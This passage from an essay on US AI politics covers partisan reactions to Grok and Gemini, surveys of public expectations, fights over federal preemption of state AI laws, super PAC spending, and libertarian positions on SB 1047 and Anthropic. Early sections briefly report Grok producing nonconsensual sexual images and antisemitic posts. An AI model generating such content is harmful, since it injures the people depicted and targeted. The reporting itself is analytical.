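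State officials were less divided. In late January, 35 attorneys general told xAI to stop Grok from making the images, delete existing ones and let X users block edits to their photographs. Cozen O'Connor's *AGs Demand XAI Do More To Stop Grok Deepfakes* (2026) lists the four leaders, two Democrats and two Republicans. One of the Republicans, Dave Sunday, announced the letter in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI* (2026). The Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026) lists all the signatories, including Idaho, Kansas, Kentucky and Oklahoma. Montana and Missouri did not sign, though they may have acted separately.

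By November the legal action had become more partisan. The Democratic attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer protection law, the same kind of law Knudsen had cited against Google. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia's Jay Jones accused the companies of removing industry-standard safeguards to attract users. SpaceXSI, the SpaceX subsidiary that answered for Grok, said it had promptly tightened protections when people misused the tool.

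### What people want chatbots to do

Voters agree more than the politicians' letters suggest. For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,756 Americans from 1 to 6 March 2024, days after Google paused Gemini's image generation. They asked respondents to rate the importance of four goals in choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

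| Goal | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable information | 6.02 |
| Preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 |
| Reducing bias and treating groups fairly | 5.54 |
| Encouraging positive values and an aspirational view of society | 4.55 |

Democrats rated all four goals higher than other respondents did. They made up 47% of the sample, counting those who lean towards the party, so the gap on the first three goals can't be enormous. Even if every Democrat had given bias reduction a 7, the others would have averaged about 4.2, just above the midpoint. The same calculation gives 2.3 for the fourth goal, so the disagreement there could be much larger. The study groups Republicans with independents, so it does not give a separate Republican figure.

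The wording is also ambiguous, because people who want less bias may have different biases in mind, such as Gemini's treatment of white people or a hiring system's treatment of Black applicants. Someone who rated bias reduction highly could easily object to Gemini's popes. The phrase "positive societal values" is even vaguer.

The study also found, surprisingly, that stronger supporters of free speech rated accuracy, safety and bias reduction as more important, although in earlier research such people often opposed moderation of social media. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not think of a chatbot's output as speech in the ordinary sense. That would help explain why officials in both parties use consumer protection law, which treats a chatbot as a product. But people who rate a quality as important when choosing a service may not want the government to require it.

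### Being told that ChatGPT is biased

Politicians' claims about bias also affect how people use chatbots. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment from December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 Americans who believed at least one economic claim that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed the claim with ChatGPT, which was told to stay truthful and had three replies to try to change their mind.

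Before the conversation, one randomly chosen group read nothing and another read that AI systems can be biased in general. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's views. A fourth read the same warning along with true details about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that he had donated to Democrats and saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photo of him with Trump.

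Agreement with the mistaken claim fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who saw the strongest warning. The share who gave up the claim entirely was 34% in the first group and 22% in the second. The general warning had almost no effect, so people were reacting to the suggestion that ChatGPT was biased against their side. Those who saw the strongest warning also argued back more.

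The effect did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats. This is close to a matched comparison, but it doesn't test concern about risk. Discounting a source after learning that it is biased can be sensible, but here it left people less accurate, at least judged by what most economists think.

Republicans who read no warning were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. They may have heard this from politicians, but they were not necessarily following a party cue, since DiGiuseppe and Robison also cite research finding that chatbots tend to lean left on American political issues.

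### Different victims or different harms

For members of Congress, which firm was accused seems to have mattered more than who was harmed. Another possible explanation is that each side notices harm to its own members. Republicans complained when chatbots slighted white people, conservatives and Trump, and Jewish Democrats were among the first to question Grok's contract. But the victims of Grok's sexual images included women and children regardless of party, so if politicians responded mainly to who was hurt, Republicans in Congress should have been at least as hard on xAI as they had been on Google. Most were easier on xAI, but several Republican attorneys general, who depend less on Trump and Musk, were not.

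The harms also call for different responses. Publishing a fake sexual image of a real person without consent is a crime, while drawing a pope as a Black woman is lawful and mostly embarrassing for the company. People can therefore want the first prosecuted and the second left to the market. That fits many Democrats, who wanted legal action over the sexual images but only asked questions about Grok's antisemitic posts, which were mostly lawful speech. It doesn't fit Hawley or Bailey, who proposed tougher treatment for the makers of biased answers than for xAI.

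Republicans have a better defence if they distinguish between a tool and its user. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told NOTUS that a good image model has to produce realistic pictures and that the user's intent is what matters. Grok's users asked for the sexual images, whereas Google's own tuning caused Gemini's errors. Someone who holds a company responsible only for what it builds into its model could blame Google more than xAI, unless xAI deliberately removed safeguards, as Virginia alleges.

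That principle should have made Republicans more critical of xAI in July 2025, when Grok's posts followed a change xAI had made to its instructions. Only three Republicans signed the two letters to Musk. Loyalty to Trump is not an obvious reason, because Trump and Musk had fallen out the month before. Some Republicans may have been unwilling to threaten a company over lawful speech, but that cannot explain Bailey, who was threatening four other companies over their chatbots' answers that same week.

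## The fight over state AI laws

Since 2025, Donald Trump and the Republican leaders in Congress have tried to use preemption, a federal rule that prevents states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject, to stop states from regulating AI. A large part of their own party has resisted. Republican voters should be easy to win over, because they tend to like Trump and dislike regulation. If they oppose preemption anyway, either his influence has limits or they don't know what he wants.

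### From a ten-year ban to a federal bill

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The clause set no federal rules in their place. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied it to federal broadband money. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican critic of the clause, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws protecting children and performers. Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours later, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, and on 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

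That vote makes the agreement look broader than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause once it was certain to lose, and the rest of the bill, which Trump badly wanted, went ahead without it. Republican senators could therefore vote against the ban with little political risk.

In November, Republican lawmakers made a second attempt at preemption, this time looking for a way to put it into the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). By then Trump had publicly called for one federal standard in place of 50 state ones. Congress passed the defence bill without preemption. This failure is better evidence of Republican resistance than the 99–1 vote, because everyone in Congress must have known Trump's position.

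A president cannot cancel state laws by decree, so in an executive order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. He also asked his advisers, including the AI investor David Sacks, to draft a "minimally burdensome" national framework for Congress. He said the framework should leave state child-safety laws alone, a concession to the critics who had helped defeat the first ban.

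In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the next proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

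Seven weeks later the same two sponsors, with two more members from each party, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its rules would depend on a developer's size, and the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. The Republican sponsors argued that uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports.

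Congress had not passed the bill when Democrats won both chambers in November. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a stronger bill with narrower preemption to pass in early 2027. The morning after the election, he thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out that Trump can still veto the result. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, which on Hashim's numbers would require 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the veto as a reason for Congress to settle on lighter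 rules.

### Which side is conservative

The technology investors and the White House appeal to free enterprise and national strength. Sacks has said the United States must "do everything we can to help our companies win", which to him means removing red tape and making the country the easiest place to build. He and Trump think a company that has to satisfy 50 legislatures will lose ground to Chinese rivals. They also object to specific requirements in Democratic states. In his order, Trump complains that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers, which is similar to the complaint Republicans made about Gemini.

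In a September 2025 speech, Senator Josh Hawley said that AI was working against "the working man, his liberty and his worth" and would install a rich and powerful elite. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, makes a similar case on his podcast, treating the technology companies as an oligarchy that Trump's movement exists to oppose. Family-policy groups such as the Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a conservative think tank, worry most about chatbots that befriend or sexualise children, and see protecting children from commerce as a conservative duty.

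Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposes the ban on the grounds of federalism, the principle that states should govern themselves where the Constitution lets them. He called the ban a subsidy to Big Tech and said that Congress could override state law but a president could not do so by executive order. Yet Florida bars its own cities from regulating driverless taxis. The two positions are legally consistent, because states have constitutional powers of their own and cities have only the powers their state gives them. But that distinction would do little to satisfy people who want decisions made locally.

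Few of these critics oppose national rules in principle. Hawley wants federal laws that would let people sue AI companies. After helping to defeat the first ban, Blackburn put forward a large federal proposal whose title refers to eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". She seems to have objected to cancelling state protections without replacing them, which is consistent with her later proposal. The SELF DRIVE Act, which House Republicans backed, would also set national standards and override state laws.

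### Democrats as defenders of the states

Democrats have defended state power throughout this fight. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, says the ban would have erased California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models before they took effect, and would have prevented Illinois from passing the first law requiring annual independent audits of the companies that build them. She adds that California's law has been in force since January and that many of the world's leading AI companies are still there. This counters the claim that any state rule drives companies away, but less than a year under one law is little evidence of the cost of 50 different ones.

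On other subjects, such as abortion and voting rights, Democrats have proposed federal bills that would override many state laws, and Republicans have opposed those bills on states' rights grounds. On these issues, each party prefers whichever level of government is more likely to produce the policy it wants.

Democrats can still claim a consistent principle by distinguishing federal floors from federal ceilings. A floor sets a minimum level of protection that states may exceed, and a ceiling sets a maximum. The ten-year ban was a ceiling with no floor under it, so a Democrat who always wants the stricter rule to win would support a national voting rights law and oppose the ban. That principle is about how much regulation there should be, though, and doesn't require any particular attachment to state government.

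Trahan celebrates the defeat of the ban, but her own bill would preempt some state laws. She can defend both positions if the federal rules in her bill are stronger than the state rules they displace, but advocacy groups disagree about whether they are. The digital-rights group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft and endorsed the July bill after the sponsors narrowed its preemption and sharpened its auditing rules, according to Capitol Releases. The sponsors and the president were the same in both months, so the group probably changed its position because of the revisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the bill preempts state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

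A party cue also does not easily explain why Democrats quickly rejected the June draft, because a Democrat had co-written it. Three years without new state protections was a real drawback for people who doubted that the Trump administration would enforce a federal law, though some members may have disliked working with Republicans on anything in an election year.

### What voters said about preemption

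The most detailed evidence on voters comes from IFS, which has campaigned against preemption. In three surveys between June and November 2025, IFS found that large majorities in both parties opposed preemption. It then surveyed almost 6,200 registered voters for *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), using a national sample and larger samples from Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan.

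Toscano and Stone say they worded the questions as neutrally as possible. As evidence, they cite respondents who commented that the survey favoured the AI industry. This is weak evidence, because people who hate AI may think even a neutral question favours the industry, and people with strong feelings are the most likely to comment.

Nationally, 62% of voters wanted states to be able to set their own rules on how businesses and households use AI. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. Most voters evidently want both levels of government to act. Support for major fines was higher when the harm was more serious. Seven in ten wanted them for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 58% for one whose AI caused a serious error in a legal case, and 43% for one whose AI gave a student wrong study help. Support in the five Republican-leaning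 states was generally at or above the national level.

The survey also asked people to react to statements by five public figures.

| Speaker | Gist of the statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against workers and serves an elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Scientific progress driven by AI will greatly improve life | 38% |
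| David Sacks | Remove red tape so that American companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and spreading it is a moral obligation | 32% |

Respondents did not see the speakers' names, so the test measures how people feel about the messages. It cannot measure the effect of party cues or show that voters trust the Pope or Hawley more than Andreessen on AI. IFS nevertheless promotes the result in *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* partly as a contest between the speakers, and a reader could easily miss that the names were hidden.

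Some messages were also easier to agree with than others. Moral discernment is hard to object to, and a person can agree with the Pope's statement without wanting any new law. Andreessen's statement makes several large claims, so someone who accepted all but one of them might still disagree. Hawley's is a better guide to opinion because it is as sweeping as Andreessen's, and it did 12 points better. Among the three favourable statements, disagreement ranged from 18% for Altman's to 31% for Andreessen's.

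To turn this into a test of cues, IFS could have shown the names to a randomly chosen half of respondents.

### The candidate experiment

Toscano and Stone ran a randomised experiment about candidates. They asked each respondent to imagine that the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district held one of three positions on AI: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants serving data centres. Respondents said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The score is the share who said more likely minus the share who said less likely, so 20% more likely and 35% less likely would give −15.

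Both Trump and Harris voters rewarded candidates who supported liability. Democrats disliked preemption, while Republicans nationally were roughly neutral. In the 17 states where Trump won his largest shares of the vote, supporters of both parties viewed Republican candidates who backed preemption very negatively. In the states where he did worst, Republicans favoured such candidates.

One explanation is that voters prefer whichever level of government their own party controls. Preemption takes power away from a Republican legislature in Tennessee, whereas in California it protects Republicans from laws written by Democrats. That motive would be partisan but unrelated to following Trump. Michigan fits this explanation less well because it is a swing state and its Republicans were among the most hostile to preemption, although Republicans in swing states as a group did not punish candidates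 for supporting it.

The finer comparisons also rest on small groups. Two candidate parties and three positions make six versions of the question, so an even split of 6,200 people would put about 1,030 in each. Dividing those again by the respondent's party and by three kinds of state leaves about 170 in each group, few enough that chance alone could move a score by about 12 points either way. The groups in Democratic states were probably even smaller, because IFS sampled five Republican-leaning states heavily.

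Toscano and Stone overstate their result when they conclude that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners for elected officials", since they found one among Republicans in Democratic states. They also describe the penalty for supporting data-centre power in Republican states as extremely modest at most, so their broad claim about accelerationism rests mostly on preemption. Preemption is unpopular with Republicans in safe Republican states, but there is little evidence that Republicans elsewhere would vote on it.

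Before Trump's order, IFS found that Republicans and Democrats overwhelmingly opposed preemption. In the survey published after the order, Republicans nationally were neutral about candidates who supported preemption. Some may have changed their views to follow Trump. But people can dislike a policy without voting against a candidate over it, so the change in the question could account for the whole difference.

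### Money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI rules in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, as well as OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. The networks spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

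Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. The divide between the networks roughly follows the companies' positions on regulation, not party. Donors may believe in those positions, but a firm also has a commercial interest in which rules its competitors must follow. Anthropic's involvement is less direct than its opponents suggest. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that the money not go to elections, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

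By Sledge's count, the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and 42% of it, $21.3 million, went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores. Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's law on advanced AI, was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Stan's total is slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million spent against Bores and about $15 million for him. Leading the Future had targeted Bores, and he lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

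The groups then largely avoided close contests. Just before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and automation. Spending on safe seats is also attractive because it buys goodwill from candidates who will almost certainly vote on AI bills the following year.

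The main exception was South Carolina, where two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost, which is unsurprising in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere. Hashim expects the results to make Congress less afraid of industry money, but he thinks AI decided few people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

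### Whether voters have heard Trump

Republican politicians knew what Trump wanted in November 2025, and enough of them resisted to stop him. His influence is clearly limited, at least over Hawley and DeSantis, who have their own supporters and can risk disagreeing with him on some issues.

Ordinary Republicans may not have noticed that Trump's campaign against state laws puts innovation ahead of safety. In the September 2026 poll *Trump and AI*, only 42% of Republicans said that he put innovation first. Preemption is also an obscure legal term, and people can have a view on chatbots for children without connecting it to a clause in a defence bill.

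Republicans who have heard Trump have also heard other Republicans, such as Bannon, contradict him. They have to rely on their own views of AI, like the people in the nanotechnology experiments who could not tell which side experts like themselves were on. The dispute with Anthropic was different because Trump attacked the company by name and few prominent Republicans told voters to take its side. Most Republicans then sided with Hegseth.

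Trump's main argument may not persuade people either. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Voters who care more about human control than about competing with China have a reason to keep state laws.

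A federal AI bill in 2027 would help separate these explanations. If Congress passes a strict one and Trump vetoes it, the news coverage will make his position much harder to miss than an executive order did. Pollsters could ask Republicans the same question about state AI laws before and after the veto, and also ask whether they know what he did. If support barely falls among those who know about the veto, ignorance of his view was not the main reason Republicans supported the laws.

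## Libertarian responses to AI safety law

Libertarians hold that government should rarely restrict private conduct. This standard is clearer than the one Republicans dispute when they argue over state AI laws, so it is easier to check whether libertarians apply it evenly. A consistent libertarian would defend an AI company they dislike against the government and oppose government favours for one they like.

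People who make libertarian arguments about AI have different interests. Think tanks and magazines are the easiest to test for selective concern, because they have published on many disputes. They include the Cato Institute, the R Street Institute, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, and *Reason*, a magazine whose publisher, the Reason Foundation, also does policy research. Investors such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks also argue for free enterprise, but they made their careers backing technology companies. There is very little evidence about libertarian voters.

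### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill to prevent catastrophes caused by the most advanced AI models. Wiener stressed that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on training a large model, or $10 million on fine-tuning (adapting an existing model), according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

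*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that the bill would have required the AI companies it covered to send safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models under their direct control. The bill defined a disaster as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), from Jacobin, a socialist magazine that criticised the veto, reports that a company whose model caused a disaster could have owed damages and further penalties if its safeguards fell short of industry best practice or government standards.

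Free-market writers attacked the bill from the start. The early version would have created a state agency that could adjust the threshold and shut down a model and anything built from it. R Street Institute's *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation* warned that as computing became cheaper, more small companies would cross the threshold. It also predicted serious harm to open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers, so a shutdown rule covering them would be almost impossible to obey. Dean Ball, then at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models".

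Legislators addressed some of these objections. Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that amendments limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", and that the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning reflected concerns from the open-source community. A threshold in dollars also weakens the point about cheaper computing, since a company that spends $5 million stays below it however much computing the money buys. R Street still joined a letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. In a Reason column, one of its employees doubted that legislators understood AI well enough to foresee its dangers. That objection would apply to almost any AI safety law, so amending the bill could not have resolved it.

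Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it covered only large and expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security." Few libertarians would accept that reason, since it is an argument for regulating smaller developers as well.

Opinion on SB 1047 did not divide along party lines. Newsom and Wiener are both Democrats, as is Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker from San Francisco, who opposed the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, though he called the decision a "tough call" and his own company, xAI, was building large models. Anthropic said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs. R Street was therefore on the same side as a leading Democrat and three of the biggest AI companies, which fits a general dislike of regulation better than party loyalty.

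### Positions on later disputes

| Dispute | Cato | *Reason* and Reason Foundation | R Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting of Anthropic | Against | Against, though the Pentagon could end the contract | Against, though the Pentagon could end the contract |
| Federal preemption of state AI laws | For, preferably by statute | For | For, especially on AI development |
| Limits on driverless cars | Would review laws that hold them back | Against union-backed limits, for basic reporting and insurance rules | Against, and for a federal framework |
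| Ban on superintelligence | — | Against | — |

The table draws on a few articles, comments and statements, so a dash does not mean that the organisation has never taken a position. Scholars also write for themselves, not only for their organisations. Mercatus's position on safety law is harder to determine. In Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026), one of its scholars wanted a workable federal standard on data privacy and favoured tax breaks for AI training at work, but neither view establishes that position.

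Anthropic is the best comparison because it has both asked for regulation and been harmed by government action. In December 2025, *Reason*'s *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* treated the company's support for regulation as a reason to be suspicious of regulation. In February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic for limiting military use of Claude, Brown's *Pentagon to Anthropic*, also in *Reason*, praised the company for standing by its principles. Brown wrote that ending the contract would be "disappointing but not outrageous", but she condemned the threats to blacklist Anthropic or force it to supply Claude without limits. She conceded that officials had not said they wanted to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but argued that a contractor should be able to set limits anyway.

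R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* also said the government could have declined to renew the contract. It noted that OpenAI's chief executive had announced a Pentagon deal with the same two restrictions, which makes it hard to believe that officials found the restrictions themselves intolerable. Jennifer Huddleston of Cato warned that a blacklist would show other companies what the government would do to change their products (quoted in the Cato Institute's *Expert Available*, 2026).

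Individuals are better evidence than *Reason*'s two articles, which had different purposes and may not reflect one person's view. Adam Thierer of R Street has campaigned for the federal preemption that Trump wants and Anthropic's allies have fought. After the government used export controls against an Anthropic model, Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours rapid technological progress, wrote that this was "nothing to celebrate" even for critics of the company's regulatory strategy, according to R Street's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*. Ball, who had attacked SB 1047 and later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, said blacklisting Anthropic could threaten its existence and was "incoherent" alongside the threat to commandeer its technology.

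Thierer, Chilson and Ball evidently did not choose sides by firm or by party. They could still have been siding with the AI industry, because a think tank that always did so would have published most of the same work. The test is what libertarians say when a company stands to gain from government. *Reason*'s article on preemption said that American AI "doesn't need industrial policy", in response to a Trump programme of coordinated funding for research. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) opposed Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed moratorium on building data centres, but agreed with him that taxpayers should not subsidise them. These are minor points in articles that mostly defend the industry, but an industry advocate would have had no reason to make them.

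### Which level of government

Libertarians traditionally dislike concentrated power in Washington because people can leave a badly governed state and other states can avoid repeating its mistakes. Thomas Massie of Kentucky, the Republican congressman most often associated with libertarianism, opposed federal preemption of state AI laws as overreach, as did Chip Roy of Texas. But 50 sets of rules obstruct trade, and most free-market think tanks put that concern first.

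A developer usually builds one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rules for all the others. The Cato Institute argues that a company might withdraw a product everywhere to avoid breaking one state's law. In *Strangling AI, One State at a Time* (Nicastro, 2025), Chilson compares states to laboratories whose experiments are harmless until the fumes escape. R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* distinguishes federalism, which divides responsibilities among governments, from "states' rights".

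This principle is reasonable, and it limits preemption as well as justifying it. If the test is whether a rule affects people outside the state, Congress may override a state law on how companies train models, but not one on how the state's own police use face recognition. Cato accepts roughly this division, leaving states free to restrict their own governments' use of AI and to enforce general laws against fraud and discrimination. The case for preemption is weaker for state laws on chatbots for children, because a company can often change how a service behaves for local users without building a new model.

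Driverless cars are a hard case for this principle. A robotaxi that only serves Boston has little effect on other cities, so by Chilson's reasoning Boston should decide. In July 2025 two city councillors proposed keeping the cars out until a committee that included union representatives had studied their effects on traffic and jobs. Any permit issued afterwards would have required a human operator in the car. Reason's *Union-Backed Boston Ordinance Would Require Drivers in Driverless Waymos* (2025) called the unions' cause protectionist, and reported without criticism that pending state bills would stop cities from regulating the cars at all.

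The Reason Foundation has a better answer to this problem. Scribner (2026), in *Reason Foundation Comments on House File 3513*, supported a statewide law in Minnesota because it rested on "nondiscrimination" and left cities and airports their traditional control over roads and traffic. Under the nondiscrimination principle, a city could presumably close a street to all cars but not just to driverless ones. The principle is coherent, but it concerns what kind of rule a government may make, so it would restrain Congress and a state legislature as much as a city council.

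In all these disputes, free-market writers tend to prefer whichever level of government would restrict companies least. Someone who values free markets above local control can do that openly, but has no special attachment to federalism. Cato's caution about Trump's method is an exception, because Cato supported preemption but criticised a faster route to it. It wrote that making "legislation" by executive order was worrying under any administration. It also objected to letting a federal agency judge which state laws made AI less truthful, because Washington's judgement of the truth could also threaten free speech.

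Jung (2026), of the free-market group TechFreedom, wrote *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* after the release of the Great American AI Act draft. Jung argued that overriding state laws would take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

### Evidence of harm and fear of harm

Free-market writers also want governments to act on demonstrated harm rather than predictions. In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Thierer and Kevin Frazier, who is affiliated with Cato and the Abundance Institute, argue that Congress made a deadly mistake by failing to pass driverless-car bills in 2017. More than 278,000 people died in US road accidents from 2018 to 2024. Thierer and Frazier blame unions, trial lawyers and safety advocates for the delay, and say speculative fears should not determine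 policy.

They admit that the bills would not have prevented all those deaths. The number the bills might have prevented is probably far smaller. If driverless cars had covered 2% of all miles over those years and prevented 80% of the deaths that human drivers would have caused on those miles, they would have saved about 4,400 people. That is a strong reason to regret the delay, but it is only 1.6% of the total. Nobody in 2017 could have known how safe the cars would prove to be, since Waymo built up most of its record later.

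Thierer and Frazier's case for preemption also depends on predictions that varied state laws will slow American AI and help China overtake it. Someone who demands results before restricting a technology ought to ask for similar evidence before overriding dozens of laws.

Libertarians have also defended unpopular companies against regulation. Waymo is a sister company of Google, which Republicans had attacked over Gemini. When San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder demanded new restrictions after a Waymo killed a local shop's cat, Reason's *The New Luddites Want To Pump the Brakes on Driverless Cars* (2025) defended the company by pointing to its safety record.

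The standard is hardest to apply to superintelligence. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. *Reason*'s *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. One listed trait is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models can do. *Reason* concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies are already developing. It also objects that the bill would criminalize reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

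Better drafting could fix the problem with existing models. The objection to punishing a capability is more fundamental, but few people apply it without exceptions. Governments already ban private possession of nerve gas without waiting for anyone to release it. A libertarian who accepts that ban agrees that some things are too dangerous to own, so the disagreement is about whether advanced AI is one of them. Crash records can show whether a car is safe because each crash kills a few people at most, but if Sanders and Casar are right about the danger, there may be no chance to correct a mistake with superintelligence.

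### The regulatory-capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In disputes about AI, the usual claim is that large companies seek rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. If every AI company had to spend $2 million a year on compliance, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it, while a start-up with $4 million would spend half. *Reason* made this argument about state AI laws, saying that large companies have the lawyers to handle them and poorly funded start-ups do not.

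In October 2025, while he was advising Trump, Sacks accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Decker, who heads the free-market advocacy group American Commitment, similarly wrote in *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* that the company would gladly use a government mandate to push customers towards its product.

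There is some evidence for the charge. Anthropic has publicly called for regulation and funded a nonprofit associated with the political network Public First. It also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors. A company that already tests its models thoroughly would pay less to meet a testing requirement than one that does not, so even a rule that covers only the largest companies could give Anthropic an advantage over some of them.

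Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, replied that the state law in dispute applied only to the largest companies. This is a good answer to the claim about start-ups. If the $2 million requirement starts at $500 million in revenue, only large companies pay it. Amodei also said that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell its services to companies under Chinese control. That shows Anthropic will accept losses for a policy, but the policy also denies Chinese companies a useful tool, so a commercial motive is still possible.

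The politics of SB 1047 are stronger evidence against the charge that safety law mainly protects big companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Anthropic gave it only qualified support. *Jacobin* presented the veto as a victory for big technology companies, while libertarians often present AI rules as a gift to them. *Jacobin*'s description better fits the companies' behaviour on SB 1047.

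The argument works better against a patchwork of state laws that apply to firms of every size, such as rules on hiring software. It also applies to opponents of regulation, because the companies and investors behind Leading the Future, the political network that favours preemption, want Congress to write rules that suit them. R Street recognised that government favour can harm competition in other ways, and its article on the Pentagon warned that punishing Anthropic would teach companies to spend money on pleasing politicians. A company that wins contracts because officials like it gains an advantage from government even without a safety rule.

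### Rules that some libertarians accept

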